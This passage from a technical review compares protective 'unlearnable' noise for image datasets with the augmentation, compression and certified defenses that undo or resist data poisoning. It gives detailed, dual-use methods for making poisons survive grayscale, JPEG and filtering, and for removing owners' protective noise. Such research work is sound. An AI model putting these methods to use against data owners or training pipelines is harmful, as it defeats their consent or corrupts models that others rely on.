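| Mixup | 95.03% | 33.65% | 31.58% | 21.15% |
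| PuzzleMix | 95.37% | 40.52% | 40.43% | 17.93% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 94.81% | 44.00% | 38.40% | 22.91% |
| DeepAA | 94.49% | 56.05% | 43.25% | 28.84% |

Feature distillation is a modified form of JPEG compression. PuzzleMix blends two images with a mask designed to keep the important parts of each. Fast AutoAugment, like DeepAA, learns an augmentation policy from data.

ARMOR gave the best protection in every row, although DeepAA still more than doubled the accuracy of a network trained on ARMOR's images. The DeepAA test favors the owner most, because the program that made the noise selected from the same list of operations as DeepAA. The test shows how the noise performs when the owner knows which operations the trainer might use but not which ones the trainer will choose.

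Mixup, PuzzleMix and feature distillation are not on the list, so they better test whether the preparation carries over. With ARMOR, accuracy stayed between 16% and 21% under all three, but it had also started lower than with ordinary error-minimizing noise. Mixup raised accuracy by 8.3 points with ARMOR and 8.6 points with ordinary noise, so the preparation did almost nothing against mixup. It seems to have helped against PuzzleMix, which raised accuracy by 5.1 points with ARMOR and 15.4 points with ordinary noise.

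Gong and colleagues also tested ARMOR without some of its parts. Averaging their CIFAR-10 results under DeepAA over five network designs gives the following accuracies.

| Noise | Average accuracy under DeepAA |
|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 58.6% |
| Robust | 45.4% |
| ARMOR, augmentation only | 44.6% |
| ARMOR, augmentation and surrogate module | 42.1% |
| ARMOR, complete | 29.7% |

Every version of ARMOR includes the augmentation, so its effect can only be estimated by comparison with ordinary error-minimizing noise, which the researchers made in much the same way. That comparison suggests a benefit of about 14 points. But the robust noise did almost as well as the augmentation-only version of ARMOR, even though it was designed to withstand nothing stronger than crops, flips and adversarial training.

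The new step size, which isn't directly related to augmentation, lowered accuracy by another 12 points. Gong and colleagues say it reduces the risk of overfitting. They didn't try it on the older kinds of noise, which it might also have improved. Much of ARMOR's lead may therefore come from better optimization in general.

The advantage over robust noise also depends on the dataset. With a ResNet-18 and DeepAA, it was 33 points on Mini-ImageNet, which has larger images, but only 2 points on CIFAR-100.

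The results on VGG-Face, a collection of face photographs, are unreliable. Gong and colleagues report 23.10% accuracy for ARMOR under DeepAA, compared with 36.86% for robust noise, and state that every method used a bound of 8/255. But their test of different bounds gives 23.10% for ARMOR at 16/255 and 70.68% at 8/255, so the main comparison appears to have allowed ARMOR twice the stated bound. The paper also reports eight results for the two older kinds of noise on these faces twice, and each pair differs by exactly 20, 30 or 40 points. For example, accuracy for error-minimizing noise under mixup is 47.96% in one table and 7.96% in another.

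ARMOR withstood mild adversarial training even though it wasn't optimized for it. At a training bound of 2/255, models trained on ARMOR's CIFAR-10 images reached 34.38% accuracy, compared with 31.47% for robust noise. On CIFAR-100 they reached 28.18%, almost twice the 14.69% for robust noise. The researchers didn't test larger bounds. ARMOR was much faster, taking 2.4 hours to make the CIFAR-10 noise on their hardware, compared with about 40 hours for robust noise.

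An owner can also use it to protect whole classes. When Gong and colleagues protected eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and trained a network with DeepAA, the network correctly classified 5.75% of test images from those eight classes and 97.45% from the other two.

### Contrastive augmentation in supervised noise

A trainer whose supervised model fails on protected images may turn to contrastive learning, which doesn't use labels at first. As well as matching two altered copies of each image, the network learns to keep the features of different images apart. If $a$ is the similarity between the two copies and $b$ the similarity between one of them and another image, a simple version of the loss is

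$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,b-a}\big).$$

The trainer then uses labels to fit a linear classifier to the learned features. Ordinary error-minimizing noise gives little protection against this method. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR, a common contrastive method, reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the noise and 91.3% without it.

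The paper's remedy, augmented unlearnable examples, keeps the supervised error-minimizing objective but uses the strong augmentations of contrastive learning (crops resized to the full image, flips, random color changes and conversion to grayscale). A setting $s$, between 0 and 1, controls their strength. In each of 60 rounds on CIFAR-10, the program trains the surrogate on 391 batches and then updates the noise on 391 batches. Each update takes five gradient steps and draws a new augmentation for each step, so the method is expectation over transformation with one draw per step.

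The method relies on the researchers' observation that ordinary supervised training with these augmentations also lowers a classifier's contrastive loss, even though the training doesn't optimize that loss. They also prove for a simplified network that a low supervised loss limits the contrastive loss, but they acknowledge that the limit is loose. Making the noise with the supervised loss took 2.7 hours, compared with 8.5 to 48 hours for three methods that optimize the contrastive loss directly.

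The researchers added the same augmentations to adversarial poisoning, which trains a network on clean images and then adds faint features of a different class to each image. The table shows test accuracy after supervised training and the range of test accuracy across four contrastive methods.

| Dataset | Images | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 95.5% | 90.7% to 92.3% |
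| CIFAR-10 | Augmented unlearnable | 18.9% | 34.5% to 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmented adversarial | 9.2% | 39.1% to 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 77.4% | 63.7% to 67.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Augmented unlearnable | 6.9% | 11.9% to 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Augmented adversarial | 7.3% | 18.6% to 21.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Clean | 77.8% | 61.8% to 65.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Augmented unlearnable | 5.1% | 4.7% to 7.5% |
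| ImageNet, 100 classes | Augmented adversarial | 14.4% | 14.5% to 24.8% |

Protection against contrastive learning was only partial on CIFAR-10 but almost complete on the ImageNet subset. The noise also works only if nearly every image carries it. When 5% of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, supervised accuracy rose from 18.9% to 75.6%.

Stronger augmentation involved a trade-off. As $s$ increased from 0 to 0.6, SimCLR accuracy on error-minimizing noise fell from 83.5% to 52.4%, but supervised accuracy rose slightly.

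They also raised the strength of each augmentation separately. For error-minimizing noise, grayscale alone lowered SimCLR accuracy from 83.5% to 58.7%, most of the full effect. Color changes alone lowered it to 79.4%, and stronger crops raised it to 88.7%. For adversarial noise, grayscale barely changed accuracy (52.0% instead of 52.3%), but stronger crops lowered it to 44.9%. Error-minimizing noise is evidently especially vulnerable to the loss of color, and optimizing it against grayscale corrects this.

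### Which augmentations matter

This weakness helps explain why papers disagree about augmentation. Zhu and colleagues write that all existing unlearnable images are "highly insensitive" to it. In their tests, a ResNet-18 trained on error-minimizing noise reached 24.17% accuracy with crops and flips, 22.90% with cutout added, 24.08% with CutMix and 27.22% with mixup. They base the claim on only those three additions, none of which alters an image's colors as DeepAA can.

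*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* tests a wider range of augmentations, and its results partly support both sides of the disagreement. The nine augmentations it describes are no augmentation, crops and flips, and seven additions to crops and flips. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Synthetic noise consists of random patterns that a linear classifier can easily separate by class, and the last column shows the paper's own noise.

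| Augmentation | Clean images | Error-minimizing | Robust | Synthetic | Linear-classifier noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.93% | 21.43% | 21.36% | 16.06% | 14.70% |
| Crops and flips | 91.45% | 24.82% | 23.24% | 23.92% | 12.87% |
| Rotation | 92.05% | 28.67% | 22.71% | 23.67% | 18.15% |
| Perspective | 93.38% | 29.77% | 26.16% | 25.28% | 19.30% |
| Cutout | 92.71% | 23.47% | 17.82% | 23.74% | 14.62% |
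| CutMix | 93.49% | 29.39% | 24.46% | 21.11% | 10.79% |
| Mixup | 93.87% | 48.26% | 24.91% | 26.41% | 11.05% |
| Channel shuffle | 91.99% | 57.64% | 64.37% | 73.04% | 10.88% |
| Grayscale | 88.84% | 89.15% | 69.35% | 82.79% | 17.01% |

Moving or covering pixels had little effect on any of the noise. Converting the images to grayscale completely removed the protection of error-minimizing noise, and shuffling the red, green and blue channels removed much of it.

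A single pixel shows how conversion to grayscale can do this. The usual formula adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. If the noise raises red by 8 steps and lowers green by 4, the gray value changes by

$$0.299 \times 8 - 0.587 \times 4 \approx 0.04,$$

which is practically nothing. Noise that raises all three channels by 8 still changes the gray value by 8. Channel shuffling doesn't shrink the noise, but it changes which color shift the network sees with each class.

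DeepAA's list includes an operation that can remove up to 90% of an image's color, and several that distort brightness and contrast. These operations could explain why Gong and colleagues found large increases and Zhu and colleagues found small ones, but nobody has tested this by running DeepAA without its color operations.

Results for Mixup are less consistent. Models trained with it on images containing error-minimizing noise reached 27.22%, 33.65% or 48.26% accuracy, depending on the paper, so details of the noise or the training must affect the result.

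The choice of operations doesn't explain everything. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, report that cutout, mixup, CutMix and AutoAugment all failed to overcome unlearnable noise, even though AutoAugment also changes colors. This may partly be because they were looking for a way to recover normal accuracy, a stricter standard that DeepAA's 56% would also fail to meet.

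A result from Dang, Sura and Xiong is harder to reconcile with *ARMOR*. They learned a policy over AutoAugment's 16 operations and blurring, and used it in otherwise standard training on images poisoned with error-minimizing noise. Accuracy stayed near 25%. They inspected the images and found that the policy was sampling combinations too weak to remove the noise. Including many operations is evidently not enough if those that disrupt the noise are applied too rarely or too mildly.

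### Noise from a linear classifier

The noise in the last column of the table held accuracy below 20% under every augmentation, although its makers didn't optimize it through any of them. They also did without a deep surrogate. Their program trains a linear classifier $W$ on the clean images, then freezes it and adjusts the noise $\delta$ for each image $x$ to lower

$$\lambda \, \ell(W\delta,\, y) + (1-\lambda) \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(W(x-\delta)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.9.$$

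The program converts the classifier's outputs to class probabilities before computing either term. The first term is low when the classifier can predict the label $y$ from the noise alone. The second is low when the published image, $x - \delta$, gives the classifier no information about its class. Because the program subtracts the noise, a network can learn to associate the negative of the noise with the label and ignore the picture.

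Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with 28 minutes for error-minimizing noise and 15 hours for robust noise. To check what the network had learned, the researchers added noise from random training images to clean test images. The network predicted the noise's label 96.36% of the time.

They suggest that noise which a linear classifier can separate is more robust in general. The table doesn't support this for color changes. Synthetic noise is linearly separable by design, but training on it with grayscale still gave 82.79% accuracy. Autoregressive noise, which links each pixel value to its neighbors, kept accuracy to 38.38% with grayscale and 14.25% with channel shuffling in the same tests, although Zhu and colleagues report that it is less linearly separable than clean CIFAR-10 images. A more likely explanation is that the linear-classifier noise is similar in all three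 color channels, as brightness often is in natural photographs, but the researchers didn't test this.

They didn't test DeepAA either, so there is no direct comparison with ARMOR. But their results weaken the case for optimizing through a long list of augmentations, since a suitable pattern can survive many of them without that optimization. JPEG compression was more damaging, raising accuracy on the linear-classifier noise to between 35% and 77%, depending on the quality setting.

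## Trainers who choose augmentation to undo the noise

A trainer who suspects that images contain protective noise can choose the operations that best destroy it, and noise built to survive one operation may not survive another. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, converted images with error-minimizing noise to grayscale before training and reached 93.01% accuracy. When they designed the noise to withstand grayscale, accuracy fell to 16.60%, but compressing the same images as JPEGs instead raised it to 76.71%.

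### Noise made for grayscale and JPEG

Protective noise gives a network a shortcut, a pattern that lets it predict the label without using the picture's content. Liu, Zhao and Larson found that simple compression weakens this pattern for 12 methods of making the noise. Two forms of this compression, grayscale and JPEG, change an image the same way every time, so an owner who expects one of them when designing the noise doesn't have to average over random draws.

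Preparing for grayscale is easy. The gray value $q$ is a weighted sum of the three color channels, so the gradient that reaches the noise in channel $c$ is the gray gradient multiplied by that channel's weight $w_c$. All three weights are positive, so the usual update by sign becomes

$$\delta_c \leftarrow \delta_c - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(w_c \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial q}\Big) = \delta_c - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial q}\Big).$$

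Every step changes red, green and blue by the same amount, so the finished noise is nearly gray and converting the image to grayscale leaves it almost intact.

JPEG compression is harder to prepare for. It divides a picture into 8 × 8 blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most heavily for the fine ones. The rounding can erase faint noise, and it also leaves the owner without a useful gradient for optimizing the noise. Noise that Liu, Zhao and Larson optimized for JPEG did not survive the compression, but they expect better adaptive noise to get past their defense.

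JPEG compression lowered accuracy from about 92% to 84% in Chen and colleagues' experiments with targeted poisons. The 76.71% accuracy on images prepared for grayscale is therefore probably not far below what a trainer using JPEG would get on unprotected images.

### Training on the worst of five copies

UEraser, which Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning the Unlearnable*, combines three random operations. One brightens or darkens the picture in irregular patches, one shuffles the color channels, and the last is TrivialAugment, an existing collection of standard augmentations. For the first 50 of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, UEraser makes five augmented copies of each image and trains only on the copy with the highest loss, as in MaxUp. After that it makes one copy per image. A faster version, UEraser-Lite, makes one copy throughout.

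The rule makes it likely that each image undergoes an operation that its noise can't survive. The program shuffles the channels of each copy with probability one half, so the chance that it shuffles none of the five copies is 1 in 32. If shuffling destroys the shortcut, a shuffled copy will tend to have the highest loss, and the network will train on that copy.

UEraser raised accuracy on error-minimizing noise from 21.24% to 93.38%, compared with 94.78% for ordinary training on clean images. Most of the gain came from the mixture of three operations, since UEraser-Lite reached 90.78%. No pair of the operations did better than 69.24%. On Fu and colleagues' robust noise, UEraser raised accuracy from 33.12% to 91.02%.

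For their adaptive test, Qin and colleagues gave the owner full knowledge of the defense. The owner made error-minimizing noise $\delta_x$ for each image $x$ by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\;\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(T_{\mathrm{adv}}(x+\delta_x)),\,y\big),$$

where $T_{\mathrm{adv}}$ applies some or all of UEraser's operations. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

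| Operations the owner prepared for | Ordinary training | UEraser-Lite | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.21% | 90.78% | 93.38% |
| Brightness patches | 24.36% | 86.05% | 92.55% |
| Channel shuffling | 19.71% | 83.46% | 91.72% |
| Brightness patches and shuffling | 25.48% | 82.49% | 89.07% |
| All three | 44.26% | 85.22% | 90.79% |

The best preparation lowered UEraser's accuracy by 4.3 points and UEraser-Lite's by 8.3. The highest-loss rule therefore added more accuracy against adapted noise (6.6 points) than against ordinary noise (2.6 points).

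Qin and colleagues conclude that adaptive poisons are hardly effective against UEraser, but the last row suggests that the attack they tested was weak. Noise prepared for all three operations left accuracy at 44.26% even under ordinary training, about twice the figure for unprepared noise. Gong and colleagues optimized their ARMOR noise for a longer list of operations and still held accuracy to 12.85% under their baseline training, so effective noise may exist within the bound of 8/255. The optimization in the UEraser test may have failed to find it, possibly because of gradient masking. The test also adapted only error-minimizing noise, which is unusually sensitive to changes of color.

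Stronger noise did not help the owner much either. UEraser still reached 89.24% with unadapted noise at twice the usual bound and 84.59% at three times the usual bound.

UEraser's lead over simpler defenses depends on whose measurements one uses. Qin and colleagues report 78.05% accuracy for grayscale on error-minimizing noise, far below the 93.01% that Liu, Zhao and Larson obtained. With the higher figure, UEraser and grayscale are practically equal against this noise. UEraser's advantage is that the trainer doesn't have to know which compression suits the noise, but training takes longer. Qin and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network usually converges after 60 epochs but needs more than 150 with UEraser-Lite.

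### Searching for operations that remove the shortcut

Dang, Sura and Xiong looked for a way to choose augmentations automatically. In their framework, the trainer first fits a surrogate to the protected images until it relies on the shortcut. The surrogate's weights $w$ then stay fixed while the program learns an augmentation policy $T_\theta$ that raises the surrogate's loss:

$$\min_\theta\; -\ell\big(f_w(T_\theta(x)),y\big) + \lambda_1\|\phi(T_\theta(x))-\phi(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\|T_\theta(x)-x\|_2^2.$$

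Destroying the picture would also raise the loss, so the last two terms penalize large changes. One compares the images' features $\phi$ in a pretrained network, and the other compares their pixels.

During the search, each stage of the policy applies every candidate operation and blends the results according to learned weights, so the program can compute a gradient for each weight. For operations without an exact gradient, the program uses an approximation. When the trainer later builds the real model, each stage draws a single operation, and those with larger weights are more likely to be drawn. The program also compares four sets of 16 to 18 operations and sequences of two or three operations, then keeps the combination that raises the surrogate's loss most. None of these choices requires clean copies of the protected images.

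Ordinary training with the learned policy left accuracy near 25%, so the researchers adopted UEraser's schedule, which uses several copies of each image for 50 epochs and one copy for the next 150. They tested six existing kinds of noise on CIFAR-10. The policy in the table comes from a search on error-minimizing noise. The random version samples from the same operations without a gradient search.

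| Noise | Learned policy | Random version | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 80.0% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| Autoregressive | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |
| Neural tangent | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| Self-ensemble | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |
| Targeted adversarial | 80.0% | 77.29% | 88.39% |
| DeepConfuse | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |

UEraser's fixed mixture beat the learned policy on every kind of noise. The learned policy did better only on clean images, reaching 95.57% to UEraser's 91.93%. The figures for both searched versions are identical for error-minimizing and targeted adversarial noise, which may be a copying error.

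The policy seems to be specialized to the noise used in the search. When Dang, Sura and Xiong repeated the search on neural tangent noise, accuracy on that noise rose from 54.95% to 85.88%. A trainer can repeat the search on any published collection without knowing how its owner made the noise. The researchers suspect that the policy still trails UEraser because of errors in the approximate gradients, a problem that usually affects poisoners rather than trainers.

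None of the six kinds of noise was adapted to the framework, and the researchers leave that experiment to future work. They argue that the framework would resist an owner who adapted the noise. If the noise survives an operation, applying it barely changes the surrogate's loss, so the search gets almost no gradient for that operation and shifts to others. This works only if the list of operations contains one that removes the noise and preserves the picture.

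### Combining pixel noise with color shifts

Wang and colleagues worked on the problem from the data owner's side. Their dual-branch noise contains the shortcut in two forms, so an operation that removes one is likely to leave the other. The method doesn't rely on optimizing the noise through particular defenses.

Both the pixel noise and the color shifts push an image toward a wrong class that is a fixed number of places after the true one in the class list. On CIFAR-10, the program alters airplanes until its surrogates tend to classify them as cats, but keeps the label "airplane". A network trained on these images learns to associate the added features with airplanes. The program computes the pixel noise in 30 gradient steps, averaging over five checkpoints of one ResNet-18. The color shifts use one constant per channel for each class, which the program finds without gradients, by trial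 and error with a group of candidate solutions.

The researchers tested the parts separately. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18.

| Noise | No defense | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, one surrogate | 28.59% | 18.68% | 80.66% |
| Color shifts, one surrogate | 32.41% | 70.93% | 47.25% |
| Both, one surrogate | 26.28% | 17.99% | 42.54% |
| Both, five checkpoints | 12.54% | 11.85% | 31.18% |

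The pixel noise withstood grayscale but not JPEG. The color shifts withstood JPEG better because a constant shift changes only the average of each block, which compression tends to preserve. Grayscale merges the three shifts into one and removes much of what distinguishes the classes.

In the main comparison, Wang and colleagues also included UEraser and ECLIPSE, which uses an image-generating diffusion model to clean the pictures.

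| Trainer's method | Error-minimizing | Robust | Dual-branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18.26% | 25.81% | 13.26% |
| UEraser | 82.08% | 43.34% | 19.55% |
| Grayscale | 89.09% | 66.16% | 10.18% |
| JPEG | 78.91% | 80.99% | 28.88% |
| ECLIPSE | 82.07% | 82.05% | 57.49% |

The UEraser result may overstate how well dual-branch noise protects data. With robust noise, UEraser reached only 43.34% accuracy in Wang and colleagues' test, compared with 91.02% in Qin and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues describe training for 80 epochs, about half of what UEraser-Lite needs to converge. If they also trained that briefly with UEraser, longer training might raise the accuracy for dual-branch noise too. On 100 classes of ImageNet, UEraser reached 49.22% with dual-branch noise and 53.40% with error-minimizing noise, so dual-branch noise nearly lost the large advantage it had on CIFAR-10.

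They also tested trainers who know how the noise works. Adding random color shifts and random pixel noise kept accuracy below 30%. Normalizing the color channels of each image and then applying JPEG was much more effective, with an accuracy of 67.97%. The reason is simple arithmetic. If the owner adds a constant $\Delta_c$ to channel $x_c$, the channel's average rises by the same constant, and

$$(x_c+\Delta_c)-\mathrm{mean}(x_c+\Delta_c)=x_c-\mathrm{mean}(x_c).$$

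Subtracting each channel's average removes the color shift, except where pixel values hit their upper or lower limit. JPEG compression can then counter the pixel noise. The same combination gave 80.91% with robust noise, so the dual-branch version still provided some protection.

### Spreading noise across the spectrum

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *FUSE* that much protective noise consists of fine detail. A low-pass filter, which blurs an image by removing fine detail, can weaken such noise. With one kind of linearly separable noise, filtering raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 13.54% to 54.16%. But filtering works less generally than the paper suggests, because with error-minimizing noise it raised accuracy only from 16.42% to 23.56%.

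Their method, spectral equalization, trains a small network to generate noise that works at every level of detail. If $\mathcal{F}$ converts an image into its component frequencies and $M$ is a mask that deletes a randomly chosen band of them, the program lowers the loss on

$$\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M\odot\mathcal{F}(x+\delta)\big).$$

The program draws a new mask at each step, which applies expectation over transformation to filters. Another term rewards noise whose energy is spread over many frequencies. The program also trains the coarse part of each image to produce the same predictions as the fine part, so that the coarse part carries the shortcut too.

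Under low-pass filtering, accuracy was 10.13% with the full method and 57.35% without the random masks and the energy term. As with crops and flips, preparing the poison for filtering preserved most of the effect that filtering would otherwise have removed.

Cai and colleagues combined the filter with JPEG compression at several quality settings, where lower quality means stronger compression.

| JPEG quality | Clean images | Error-minimizing | Spectral equalization |
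|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.24% | 81.93% | 54.56% |
| 20 | 84.40% | 80.30% | 35.16% |
| 50 | 86.09% | 69.07% | 25.41% |
| 90 | 87.90% | 25.48% | 10.98% |

The strongest compression removed more than half of the protection but also reduced accuracy on clean images. Mixup and CutMix left accuracy below 15%. The paper's defenses don't include UEraser or grayscale, so it is unclear whether noise that survives every filter would also survive a change of color.

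The 10.80% accuracy with spectral equalization under adversarial training needs an independent check. Accuracy with clean images was 84.99%, which is typical of a training bound of 8/255, the same as the owner's. At equal bounds, even the strongest noise in the comparison by Zhu, Miao and colleagues left accuracy at 70.56%.

### Who moves last

An owner has to choose the noise before publishing an image, but anyone who copies the image can wait for a better way to remove the noise. Photographs protected with error-minimizing noise in 2021 became usable for training in 2023, when trainers learned that converting them to grayscale was enough to undo the protection. In 2026 the owner could add dual-branch noise to new photographs, but not to the copies other people already had.

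The trainer can also try several methods and keep the best model, so the highest accuracy matters more to a data owner than the average. Wang and colleagues summarize protection by averaging accuracy over ordinary training and seven defenses, which gives 23.29% for their noise and at least 39.58% for each of 12 older kinds. The highest accuracy with their noise was 57.49% in that comparison and 67.97% once the trainer combined channel normalization with JPEG compression. Each of the older kinds allowed at least 72%. These maximums are lower bounds, because a trainer who tried more methods could do better.

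A defense need not involve augmentation. Noise that reduces a new network to guessing may have little effect on a pretrained one that already recognizes the objects. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on images with error-minimizing noise and reached 66% accuracy, compared with 22% for a network trained from scratch. Adding UEraser raised accuracy to about 95%. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned part of CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and their captions, and reached 86.24% with their own noise and 90.52% with clean images.

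To use this advantage, a trainer has to notice the noise. Holding back some of the protected images for validation won't reveal it, because they contain the same shortcut. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023), a network trained on images with error-minimizing noise scored 99.99% on protected validation images and 10.02% on clean ones.

The researchers first train a very simple network on the suspect images to check for protective noise. A linear classifier could fit only 46.53% of the clean CIFAR-10 training set, but it fit 99.93% once each class had its own random pattern. If a linear or two-layer network fits more than about 70% of a collection, the trainer can suspect protective noise. The researchers then use stronger augmentation and adversarial noise from a two-layer network to make the shortcut harder to learn. This defense did little against the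 newer noise. Accuracy was 11.49% against the dual-branch method and 25.07% against spectral equalization.

Noise that delays useful training by two years may still be enough for an owner whose photographs lose their value in that time. The trainer also has to search for an augmentation that works, train for longer and accept any loss of accuracy. But an owner who wants permanent protection needs noise that withstands methods nobody has invented yet, and tests against today's defenses can't show that it will.

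In targeted poisoning, the poisoner also acts before the trainer, but the trainer has much less reason to look for a better defense. Testing the model on clean images quickly exposes protective noise, whereas a targeted poison barely changes overall accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network with 92% accuracy already misclassifies about 800 of the 10,000 test images, so one more mistake would not stand out. The trainer usually picks an augmentation, trains the model and puts it to use.

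An attacker therefore has to defeat only the augmentation used in that training run, unlike an image owner, whose protection has to survive every method that anyone applies to the images later. Retraining with a stronger defense could remove a targeted poison, but it would not undo a mistake the model had already made, such as letting a particular bag through a security check. A trainer who wants protection from targeted attacks has to choose a strong augmentation in advance, without knowing whether the data is poisoned.

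## What a certified defense guarantees that an augmentation test does not

In the adaptive test by Borgnia and colleagues, MaxUp with cutout stopped 80% of gradient-matching attacks, but an attack that nobody has tried might succeed more often. A certified defense comes with a proof that no poisoning within a stated limit can change a stated outcome. If $f(D, x)$ is the answer that a model trained on dataset $D$ gives for test image $x$, the proof establishes

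$$f(D', x) = f(D, x) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ with } d(D, D') \le r,$$

where $d$ might count the images that differ and $r$ is the limit. A test checks this equation only for the poisoned datasets that researchers happened to make. The proof covers every dataset within the limit, even if the poisoner knows the defense and has unlimited computing power. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives the prospect of stronger adaptive attacks as a reason to want such proofs.

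The guarantee holds even if the trainer has only the poisoned dataset. If no change of up to $r$ images would alter the answer, and the attacker changed at most $r$ images, the unknown clean dataset would give the same answer. That answer can still be wrong, but the poisoning didn't cause the error.

### How privacy limits a poisoner

In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia and colleagues try to provide a proof of this kind for image mixing. The trainer averages $k$ random images with equal weights, then adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The proof relies on differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect the result of a random procedure. A procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one image and any set $U$ of results,

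$$P[\mathcal{M}(D') \in U] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\mathcal{M}(D) \in U].$$

For a targeted attack, $U$ can be the set of results that lead to a network giving the poisoner's label. If the poisoner alters $l$ images, the inequality applies once for each image, so the chance of success is at most $e^{l\varepsilon}$ times the chance with clean data. Suppose a clean network gives the poisoner's label 1% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, altering 500 images can raise this to at most $e^{0.5} \times 1\% \approx 1.65\%$, whatever method the poisoner uses.

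Mixing helps because each image contributes only $1/k$ of its pixel values to a mixture, so less noise is needed to hide it. For $T$ mixtures drawn from $n$ images, the theorem gives

$$\varepsilon = T \log\Big(1 + \frac{k}{n}\big(e^{1/(k\sigma)} - 1\big)\Big) \le \frac{T}{k\sigma}.$$

The simple bound on the right is $k$ times smaller than $T/\sigma$, the bound for noise alone. This is the basis for the paper's claim that mixing makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger.

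The experiments used noise scales from 2/255 to 32/255, and the paper's privacy calculation sets $n = T = 50{,}000$ for CIFAR-10. With these values, the exact formula gives the following $\varepsilon$.

| Noise scale | No mixing | Two images | Four images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5,830,000 | 2,680,000 | 1,120,000 |
| 16/255 | 256,000 | 5,470 | 211 |
| 32/255 | 2,810 | 105 | 25 |

None of these values gives useful protection. Keeping the success rate of a 500-image attack below 50%, starting from 1% on clean data, would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.008. The smallest value in the table is more than 3,000 times that, which is too large to usefully limit even an attack that alters a single image.

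A useful guarantee would require a noise scale $\sigma$ of about 128, where 1 is the full range of a pixel value. Mixing would then add almost no privacy, because each image would appear in $k$ times as many mixtures. The exact $\varepsilon$ would be close to $1/\sigma$ for any small $k$.

The table also overstates the guarantee. It is based on 50,000 mixtures, but a trainer who draws new ones in each of 40 epochs makes 2 million, which multiplies $\varepsilon$ by 40. The theorem assumes that the pixel values of any two images differ by at most 1 in total, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation of up to 16/255 per value can alone add up to about 193.

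The guarantee doesn't explain the protection seen in the experiments. It does not cover MaxUp with noise, which stopped the adaptive attack completely, and four-way mixup without noise has no finite $\varepsilon$. Borgnia and colleagues acknowledge that private training usually protects better than the theory guarantees, since the guarantee is for the worst case. They also found that the theory predicted the success of mixup with noise surprisingly well. Trainers may find $\varepsilon$ useful for comparing settings, but the evidence that any setting stops an attack still comes from testing.

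### Certification by vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains a guarantee by limiting how many models each training image can affect. A fixed rule, based on the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns every training image to one of $k$ groups. The defender trains a separate network on each group, and the networks vote on each test image. Adding or removing a training image changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

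Suppose that 60 of 100 networks vote for "dog", 30 for "cat" and 10 for other classes. The poisoner does the most damage by turning dog votes into cat votes, because each change narrows the gap of 30 by two. After 14 changes, "dog" still leads 46 to 44, and after 15 the two are tied at 45. The program breaks ties in favor of the class listed first, so the prediction survives 15 changed votes if "dog" is listed before "cat" and 14 if it is listed after.

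In general, if the leading class $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the prediction survives

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

A prediction that survives 15 changed votes is guaranteed to survive only seven altered images. Altering an image can move it to another group, which counts as one removal and one addition, so it can change two votes.

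The proof doesn't depend on how the networks learn, so the trainer can still use crops and flips, as Levine and Feizi did on CIFAR-10. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors. Poisoning within the limit can't change the answer for an image with a trigger, although the trigger might still fool networks trained on clean data.

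### Certified budgets and the 1% attack

The table shows how much poisoning at least half of the test images can provably withstand in Levine and Feizi's experiments. The number of altered images is half the number of certified additions or removals, rounded down. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Groups | Additions or removals | Altered images | Share of training set | Clean accuracy |
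|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 4 | 0.008% | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 2 | 0.004% | 55.65% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0.026% | 89.20% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 224 | 0.37% | 95.85% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 254 | 0.42% | 93.36% |

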